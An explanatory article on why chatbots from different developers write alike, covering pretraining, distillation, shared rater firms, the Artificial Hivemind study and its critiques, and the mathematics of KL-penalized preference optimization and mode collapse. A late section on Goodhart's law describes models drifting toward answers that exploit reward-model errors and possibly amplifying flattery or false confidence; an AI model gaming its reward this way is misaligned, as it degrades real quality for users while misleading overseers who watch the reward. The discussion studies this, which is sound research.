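# Why chatbots from different developers write and answer alike

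## How chatbots are trained and what it means for them to grow alike

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Many companies and research institutes build these models separately, and the largest keep much of their method secret, but their chatbots often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the largest group of answers compared time to a river.

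That result is much stronger evidence that the models resemble each other than that they have drifted away from the way people write. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and traces it back to Heraclitus. Models that keep choosing it may be repeating what people say, and Jiang and colleagues did not give people the same task. To keep the two claims apart, it helps to know how a developer makes a chatbot, and at which points rival developers may be using the same materials.

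### From predicting text to answering questions

A model is first trained to predict text. The developer collects a very large body of text, feeds the model a passage up to some point, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't always answer questions. After a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, since web pages contain both. The program picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A model therefore has a distribution of answers, meaning everything it might write in reply to a prompt, each with its probability.

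The fullest public record of this process comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage in the making of one family of models, and the team also released the data. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens in their main text collection, 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. The team says other open projects use largely the same types of source. Anyone can download Common Crawl, so web text is the first thing competing developers are likely to share, though commercial developers seldom publish what data they use and in what proportions, so outsiders can't work out the overlap.

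Developers also choose which web pages to train on, and chatbot text can influence that choice. The Olmo team scored each page with a small program that estimates quality, then repeated the best-scoring pages several times in training. The team trained that program on four collections of examples of good text, including WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Pages that read like chatbot conversation therefore presumably scored higher, before any assistant training began. In a later stretch of 100 billion tokens, the team deliberately mixed in instructions and worked-out reasoning. So a base model may already reflect chatbot-like text, which complicates any study that uses one as a stand-in for human writing.

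Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. People can write the example answers, but having an existing model write them is far cheaper. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. It doesn't require access to the teacher's inner workings, only a large file of its answers.

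Olmo 3 is a clear case of a model trained on other models' answers. The version that reasons at length before it answers learned from about 2.3 million examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) identifies the teachers behind them as QwQ-32B and R1, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. For the version that answers directly, the example answers came from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. To remove some of what the teachers might pass on, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out answers that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Such filters are much less likely to catch a favourite adjective or a habit of ending on a question than a company's name.

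Preference optimization usually comes next. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers first train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers by predicting raters' choices, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. Others train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Both methods commonly include a penalty for differing too much from a reference model, typically a copy of the chatbot from before this stage.

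When the raters are people, rival developers may hire them through the same firm. Reuters (2025) named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as users of one data-labelling company, Surge AI, whose customer page, *Stellar Data*, displays research connected with all three. American and Chinese developers may also be starting to share contractors. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the San Francisco firm Mercor wants more clients in Asia, including Chinese model developers. However, none of these reports shows that the same people rated answers for competing models, and two clients of one firm can write different instructions and get different workers. Still, raters' judgments are likely to be correlated when a small number of firms supply the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that workers who share policies,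 software and schedules can have common leanings, which collecting more labels from them may not cancel out.

Other models can influence human ratings too. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could consult a search engine or chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek when deciding which answer was better. They generally still read the answers themselves, so the chatbots' influence on the final labels is hard to estimate.

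For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team used no raters at this stage. It built 200,000 pairs of answers, each with one from a large Alibaba model, Qwen3 32B, and one from the much smaller and weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and always treated the large model's answer as the better one. When the team trained a development version to imitate more of the large model's answers, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team instead used the same kind of answers as the preferred half of each pair, the score rose to 72.9. A model can apparently learn from the difference between two of another developer's models even after imitation has stopped helping.

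The newest common step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to one problem, a program checks each of them (for example, by comparing a number with the known solution or running computer code against tests), and the algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Developers can use the same problems, many of which come from public collections. Two models that solve the same equation correctly will give the same solution, so their agreement is no sign that one copied the other. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, the Olmo team had Qwen3 32B grade the replies, so another developer's model shaped this stage as well. The team also dropped the penalty for straying from a reference model, and it describes dropping it as common practice.

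### Three quantities that can move separately

Claims that chatbots are growing alike usually involve one of three measurements. Within-model repetition is how similar one model's answers to the same prompt are. Between-model similarity is how similar different models' answers to the same prompt are. Distance from human writing is how much the distribution of a model's outputs differs from that of human writing for the same task.

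An invented example shows why repetition within a model, similarity between models and distance from human answers cannot substitute for one another. Suppose that people who need a metaphor for time choose a river 60% of the time, a thief 20% and a weaver 20%. Models A and B choose from the same three options, and two answers count as similar only if they name the same one. Repetition is the chance that two answers from one model match, and between-model similarity is the chance that an answer from A matches an answer from B. Distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its mix to match the human one. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $h_i$ are the shares of option $i$ for model A, model B and people, then A's repetition is $\sum a_i^2$, its similarity to B is $\sum a_i b_i$, and its distance from people is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum |a_i - h_i|$.

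| Model A: river / thief / weaver | Model B: river / thief / weaver | Repetition (A, B) | Between-model similarity | Distance from people (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44 | 0, 0 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.4, 0.4 |
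| 20 / 60 / 20 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.44, 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Two models, A and B, that always answer "thief" repeat themselves completely, match each other completely, and are at a distance of 0.8 from people. If B always answers "weaver" instead, between-model similarity drops from 1 to 0 and the other figures stay the same, because both models still differ from the human distribution, but in different directions. If both always answer "river", only the distance changes from the first case, halving to 0.4, because most people would have given that answer. Repetition can also change alone, as in the last two rows, where A replaces half of its "weaver" answers with "thief" and becomes more repetitive without getting closer to B or further from people.

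In the top row, both models reproduce the human mix exactly, and their answers still match 44% of the time, as would the answers of two people picked at random. That rate is a baseline, the similarity expected without the effect being tested, and a similarity score means little without one to compare it with.

### Measuring similarity between real answers

Real answers rarely come from a menu of three, and two paragraphs can make the same point in different words. Researchers therefore usually measure embedding similarity. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Developers train it so that texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows $u$ and $v$:

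$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only direction counts. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A model's within-model repetition is the average score over all pairs of its answers. The between-model similarity of two models is the average score over pairs with one answer from each.

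Two answers with a similarity score of 0.75 may have no idea in common, because most of the score reflects their shared subject and the shared form of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical score of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts, which share neither topic nor vocabulary. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

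*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and collected 50 answers per model and prompt. It measured how similar these answers were to one another, and did the same for answers that volunteers had written to the same prompts. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Asking a second model thus adds some variety, though less than asking a second person. The human figure is a baseline for the other two, but it does not show how close the models' answers are to human writing. The models' answers, which cluster more tightly, could sit in the middle of the range of human answers or off to one side.

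Basque was the only one of the 13 languages in which different models were less alike than different people. Single models still repeated themselves more than people repeated each other, so similarity between models and repetition within one model can differ in real data as well as in invented examples. The Basque result may partly reflect gibberish, which some of the smallest models produced in languages such as Basque, and which lowers a similarity score just as real variety does.

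### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main reasons for the resemblance. The first is that repeated optimization moves models away from human writing and towards a narrow range of answers that score well. The second is that developers train on the same data and the same human preferences, so their separate efforts produce similar models. The third is that developers train their models on one another's outputs, which passes traits from one model to the next.

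The three causes can combine. Optimization may narrow a teacher model's answers to those that suit tastes common among raters, and distillation may then pass those answers on to a student model whose developer never hired a rater. Olmo 3 was trained on web text from the common pool, used other developers' models as teachers and as judge, and went through several rounds of optimization, so a resemblance between it and Qwen3 would not by itself show which of these was responsible. Jiang and colleagues faced the same problem with the river metaphor. They suggested shared data pipelines and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, but left the testing to others.

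## Do chatbots from different developers give the same answers?

When given open-ended requests, chatbots from different developers seldom produce identical text, but their answers are usually more similar to one another than different people's answers are. Most researchers use such requests because they have many good answers, whereas two chatbots may agree on a factual question simply because both are correct, though shared mistakes can be revealing. Researchers disagree about how much more similar the chatbots' answers are, and much of the argument concerns the work of Jiang and colleagues.

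### Fifty answers each to real requests

Earlier work on repetition mostly used artificial tasks, such as asking a model for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues wanted requests from real users, so they took them from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that the Olmo team also used. They started with 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4 and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, pick out those with more than one good answer. The resulting set, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58% ask for creative writing, and about 15% ask for ideas.

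Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported on 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The models repeated themselves even though the settings excluded only the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the total probability. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers, and the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

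Answers from different models were nearly as close, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so two models could score high even when their developers were different companies in different countries. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's commercial models tended to score high with other companies' models.

Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Alibaba models gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The iPhone text matches only in fragments, but it is better evidence about rival developers because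 the two models came from different companies. Advertising copy is also full of stock phrases, and human copywriters might have produced the same ones.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, found the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

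### People and models on the same creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and chatbots three standard creativity tests to see whether people's answers overlap as much as chatbots' do. In one, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In another, they start from a given word and write the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett chose these tests partly because the answers are short lists, which leave little room for style. In a short story, similar sentence patterns could make two models look alike even if their plots had nothing in common.

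The researchers tested 22 models but used seven for the main comparison, each from a different developer: AI21, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They compared these models with 102 people recruited online. They joined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one string and measured the embedding similarity between strings. The table converts their reported distances into similarities.

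| Test | Between different models | Between different people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Chain of associations | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 |

These scores are lower than those of Jiang and colleagues because the texts and the embedding program were different, so only the contrast between the columns matters. On every test, the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Individually, models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the chain of associations. A user who saw only one model's list would have had no reason to suspect that models from six other companies would give similar ones.

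The format of the answers might have created some of the gap. With the first wording of the object test, models wrote longer answers than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. When they also repeated the comparison using only one-word answers, similarity was 0.292 between models and 0.150 between people. The gap was half its earlier size but still large. Phrasing may have accounted for the half that disappeared, though single words also give an embedding program less information to compare.

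Wenger and Kenett next tested whether models from one company were more alike than models from different companies. On the object test, five of Meta's Llama models had an average similarity of 0.559, against 0.555 for the unrelated models. Changing developer added almost no variety in this comparison, but the comparison was very small, and they calculated that it had little chance of detecting a real difference.

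The main result has weaknesses too. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the extremely small probabilities that Wenger and Kenett report for a chance result probably overstate the certainty. All seven models date from 2024. Some of the online participants may have used a chatbot, but that would have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller. Wenger and Kenett compared the online participants with people who had taken the tests in person, mostly before chatbots were common. The online participants' answers varied more on two tests and slightly less on the object test. *PNAS Nexus* published a later version of the paper, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026).

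### One dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones

The work of Jiang and colleagues became famous for a scatter plot of 1,250 metaphors for time. They described the answers as forming two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. The researchers who traced the river metaphor back to Heraclitus found in their 2026 critique that this description was wrong.

The critics collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. A language model then read each answer and recorded what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. In the original set, the next most common comparison was to a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. More than half of the weaving answers came from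 one model that gave long lists of possible metaphors. Without that model, the original answers still contained 78 different comparisons.

One metaphor was dominant, and many others were rare. The second cluster was largely a product of the plot. The standard method for plotting embeddings in two dimensions keeps only the two directions in which the points vary most. In the critics' data, those directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variation, so most of the differences between answers didn't appear in the plot. When the critics ran clustering methods on the full vectors, they found many more than two groups.

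The correction makes the example more striking in one respect. If 90.2% of answers mention a river, two answers from different models will both mention one about 81% of the time. If 80.5% do, both will mention one about 65% of the time. This shows that different models produce similar ideas, and it doesn't rely on embedding scores, which have separate weaknesses. But the models also produce a long tail of other metaphors, so the task for a developer or user would be to make those more likely.

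Chatbots' metaphors for time are also unusually uniform. The critics asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve subjects, and time was the most repetitive subject on both of their measures of repetition within a model. It was the third most repetitive when they pooled the models' answers. Anyone who knows the work only through the river metaphor will therefore overestimate how alike chatbots are. The averages over 100 requests don't depend on that example and need to be checked in a different way.

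### Similarity without a fair baseline

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. These scores are far below 0.8 partly because the paired answers have no subject in common. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, whoever wrote them.

The critics wanted to know how often two answers to the same request score above 0.8 when their ideas differ. They sorted the original answers by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, they used a clustering program to group the embeddings, and for 15 of those requests, they also used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to identify each answer's main idea. They then compared only answers from different groups.

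| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by a clustering program | 61% | 32% |
| All answers from one model, in the original work | 81% | 61.2% |

A score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea, because between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But the original pairs did so two to three times as often, and the critics accept that this excess is real but smaller than the first comparison implied. The ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues describe 61.2% as a share of pairs, while the chart behind it seems to sort requests by their average similarity.

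The excess also reflects repetition within a model, because the last row of the table compares each model with itself. The nearest equivalent for models from rival developers is their average similarity, which ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, so the two models at the bottom of the range gave answers about as similar as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The answers from DeepSeek-V3 and qwen-max, at the top, were much more similar. The original scores support a clear resemblance between some pairs of models and very little between others.

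The stricter baseline may be too strict because it comes entirely from answers that models wrote. If all chatbots share a polished, slightly promotional style, their answers will score high even when the ideas differ. The baseline subtracts this shared style, which is part of what people mean when they complain that chatbots sound the same. The critics found almost no sign of a shared style in answers to different requests, where two answers by one model scored 0.111 and two by different models scored 0.109. They acknowledge that it could still matter when the subject is the same, and that only human answers could settle the question.

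The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to call high or low, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who had each written 50 answers. If all 25 models answered in exactly the same way, any 50 answers would be like a random draw from the 1,250. Each model would have about a 12% chance of being absent, so roughly 22 would appear. If the models' answers were completely separate, only one model would appear, and eight is closer to that.

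Jiang and colleagues have revised their paper, and the current text is more cautious than the wording the critics quote. It describes the pairs from different requests as a guide to the scale and calls them "not a matched baseline". The scatter plot's caption now refers to two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection, although the main text still refers to two primary visual clusters. The percentages the critics quoted have not changed. The critics argue that collecting human answers to the same requests would be the most valuable next step.

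### Human answers to the same requests

Human-written answers are hard to collect now that anyone can ask a chatbot to write them. The critics ran a small trial with paid online workers on three prompts, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and left the results out. Davey and colleagues instead used an existing collection, OpenAssistant2, for which about 13,500 volunteers had written messages in many languages. They chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, most of them with at least three human answers.

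Davey and colleagues compared 23 models from five families: Olmo 2, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral, and Cohere's Aya Expanse. Similarity averaged 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were, and each of the eight exceptions involved one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish outside English. Even the two least similar families averaged 0.717. These results are better evidence than the original scores on whether different developers' models resemble each other, because the people and the models answered the same prompts.

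The human average is also lower than the critics' stricter baseline, which is their figure for model answers with different ideas. Both numbers come from the same embedding program. Chatbots may therefore sound more alike than two people do even when their ideas differ, which would mean that a shared manner of writing raises the baseline. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different prompts and languages.

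The main reason for caution is that the models' answers were much longer, averaging 2,337 characters against 585 for the human ones. A long answer tends to cover most of the obvious points about a subject, so two long answers may look alike just because they are long. Davey and colleagues tested this for within-model repetition by cutting every answer to its first 500 characters. On one of the embedding programs they used as a check, the gap between models and people fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. The models also repeated themselves more than people did on a third embedding program and on a simple count of shared letter sequences. Davey and colleagues did not run any of these checks on the similarity between different models, where the gap was less than half as large. Length could explain some of that gap, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

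Three human answers per prompt give only three pairs, so the human score for any one prompt is very noisy. But the noise doesn't consistently raise or lower the score, and much of it cancels out in the overall average across 390 prompts.

Three people's answers to a prompt are too few to show how common each answer is among people in general. Suppose again that 60% of people would compare time to a river. All three would choose the river about 22% of the time, and none would choose it about 6% of the time. A researcher who saw either result would badly misjudge how popular the river is. This data therefore can't show whether models favour the river, or any other answer, more than people do.

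Because of the same shortage, the study did not measure how far the models' answers were from human writing. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the human answers were spread thinly across the region where the models' answers clustered. That is consistent with models producing a narrow range of what people write. But each plot mixed all the prompts in a language, and each axis captured only 5% to 10% of the variation, so the plots could easily have hidden a systematic difference between models and people.

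The volunteers wrote the prompts and answers for a project that was gathering material to train chatbots. Developers have been free to use that material, so some of the tested models may have learned from it. People in different countries did not answer translations of the same prompts, so differences between languages may partly be differences in subject. Ten of the 13 languages are European.

Davey and colleagues measured how well 21 of the models translated from English into each of the other languages. The better a model translated into a language, the more its repetition in that language exceeded the human level, which suggests that uniformity isn't a fault of weak models. The pattern held with all three embedding programs and when they left out cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language. But it is only a correlation, and it concerns models repeating themselves, so it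 doesn't follow that better models will also become more like other developers' models.

### Commercial models and requests for originality

All the models in the multilingual study had open weights, which anyone could download and run. Most people use commercial chatbots, whose developers keep the weights private. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models and five open ones. Each model received a sentence or short story and had to write ten analogies expressing the same relationship in terms of another subject. Even when the instructions asked for creative and diverse analogies, the ten answers fell into only about two groups of subjects on average. The average for xAI's Grok 4.5 was 3.5. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used a few subjects, including books and quiet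 rivers.

Shen and colleagues compared developers using MAUVE, which scores how much two collections of text overlap, with 1 as the maximum. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overlapped less with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so the resemblance is evidently uneven among the leading companies as well. Some overlap was inevitable because the models all worked from the same sentences, and Shen and colleagues did not score people's writing in the same way.

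Wenger and Kenett tested whether different instructions could make models' answers less alike. They changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's request. With the default prompt, which told the models to be helpful assistants, the similarity between models on the object test was 0.541. A prompt that demanded bold, original answers and promised $200 for the best score lowered it to 0.424, about two-fifths of the way to the human figure of 0.262. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal lowered it, to 0.508, so part of the reduction may come from moving a model away from its usual instructions.

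Jiang and colleagues tried changing how the program picks tokens. They used min-p, a method its inventors had promoted as a source of variety, but much of the repetition remained. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. The critics object that one failed method can't rule out all the others, and that the human ratings min-p's inventors collected show no gain in variety. In the current version, Jiang and colleagues describe training as one important part of a wider solution.

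The critics then tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on their 15 models and twelve subjects. In some they asked for originality, in one they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and in another they told it to work out what most models would write and avoid that. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The number of ideas, counted so that rare ones add little, rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. Many more answers became too unusual or too muddled to sort, and nobody checked their quality.

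Most of the gain came from variety within each model. The models' average positions moved apart less, and on one of the critics' three measures they did not reliably move apart. *IDEAFix* (2026), a separate test of design ideas, found a similar pattern. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from several providers still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital products and new technology.

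## The view that repeated optimization pulls models away from human writing

People who rate chatbot answers try to pick the better one, but they may also respond to length, a confident tone or an impressive word. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give higher scores for all of these, and preference optimization then makes the chatbot produce more of them. Holders of this view think this explains much of the resemblance between chatbots. They expect each round of optimization to bring less real improvement and more of the traits that win comparisons without making answers better. In their view, the models therefore move away from human writing together, and will continue to do so as long as developers keep optimizing them.

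### An imperfect measure under pressure

This view is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that the law comes from economics. In chatbot training, the measure can fail because raters prefer something other than good writing, or because the reward model, trained on a limited number of their choices, mispredicts what they prefer.

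The best-known measurement of misprediction dates from 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized models against learned reward models and scored the results with a separate, fixed reward model that stood in for human judgement. The fixed model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the caveat that the stand-in for human judgement was itself a model, so the result may not carry over exactly to chatbots that people rate.

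The decline sets in later when the developer has more rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of raters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The achievable improvement grew roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the chatbot may diverge from the reference model. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Repeated optimization on one set of ratings should therefore run out of useful signal fairly quickly.

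AI safety researchers worry about this pattern for reasons that have little to do with prose. *The Veto Variable* presents it as the mechanism that turns aligned behaviour into misaligned behaviour as optimization pressure grows. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make the problem worse, potentially with catastrophic results. But Goodhart's law alone doesn't imply that the problem will keep growing. A developer who optimizes once and keeps the model close to its starting point may end up with a flaw of a fixed size, which testers can look for. The danger grows only if the pressure accumulates over rounds of training and model generations, with each starting roughly where the last ended.

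Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest that a chatbot's overuse of certain words "can be seen as a sort of misalignment". If repeated optimization can turn a faint preference among raters into a conspicuous verbal habit, it might also amplify a faint preference for flattery or false confidence. Overused words would be a harmless way to observe this effect, since they are easy to count and it matters little whether a chatbot writes "intricate" too often.

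### What a penalty for leaving the reference model does

Whether the pressure accumulates depends largely on the reference model, and the mathematics is short enough to give in full. Suppose that a prompt has a set of possible answers $y$. The reference model gives each answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the reward model gives it the score $r(y)$. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

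$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model matches the reference model and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

To find the maximum, define a candidate solution, with $Z$ as the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

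$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The second sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi_{\text{new}}$. The candidate $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp(r/\beta)$ is therefore the optimum. For any two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$.

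In an experiment by Juzek and Ward, raters preferred texts rich in the words that chatbots overuse, but by odds of only 1.1 to 1 (52.4% to 47.6%). Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two texts equals the logarithm of the raters' odds, here $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. If two versions of a passage differ only in wording and have this reward gap, one round of optimization with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the model's odds of producing the favoured version by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6, which is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

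A second round multiplies the odds by another 2.6 if the developer makes the latest model the new reference. If the original model stays as the reference, the optimum does not change. The table shows both cases for a wording that the original model used 1% of the time.

| Rounds | Latest model as reference: odds multiplied by | Share of answers | Original model as reference: odds multiplied by | Share of answers |
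|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 18 | 15% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 5 | about 120 | 55% | 2.6 | 2.6% |

The example is greatly simplified. Juzek and Ward compared whole texts with many such words against texts with few, so the gap for any single word would be smaller. The calculation keeps the gap constant, but raters may tire of a word that turns up everywhere, and their preference would then shrink or reverse. It also assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum, but a developer may stop well before that point.

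$\beta$ matters even more. At 0.01, a single round would multiply the odds by about 15,000, far more than five rounds at 0.1 combined. Some developers, including the Olmo team, drop the penalty in reinforcement learning, and then the formula sets no limit on the drift. A model can therefore move far from its starting point in one long, weakly restrained round as well as over many restrained ones.

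Repetition can also turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible answers. The good answer has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the mediocre one has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The bad answer is rare and has a quality of 0.4, but it gets the highest reward, 0.64, because it exploits an error in the reward model. The next table applies the formula to these numbers, with $\beta = 0.04$ and a new reference model after every round.

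| Rounds | Good / mediocre / bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 91% / 3% / 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 90% / 0% / 10% | 0.622 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 67% / 0% / 33% | 0.627 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 14% / 0% / 86% | 0.637 | 0.47 |

The first round helps because it nearly eliminates the mediocre answer. After that, the reward rises slightly while the quality falls, and by the fifth round the model is slightly worse than it was before any optimization. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. If every round used the original model as the reference, the quality would stay at 0.86 regardless of the number of rounds.

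### Why this objective concentrates probability

The same formula explains why optimization tends to leave a model with few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes the loss of variety, even when training works perfectly. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, scoring just 0.01 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to it by about 22,000.

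Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two correct solutions to a mathematics problem earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model, so an unusual solution stays unusual. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and found that this produced more variety without a loss of quality.

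*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, with the penalty only counteracting it. This is compatible with a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too, so it can't collapse onto one answer. The proof still allows an answer to have a probability of one in a million, and hardly any user would ever see such an answer.

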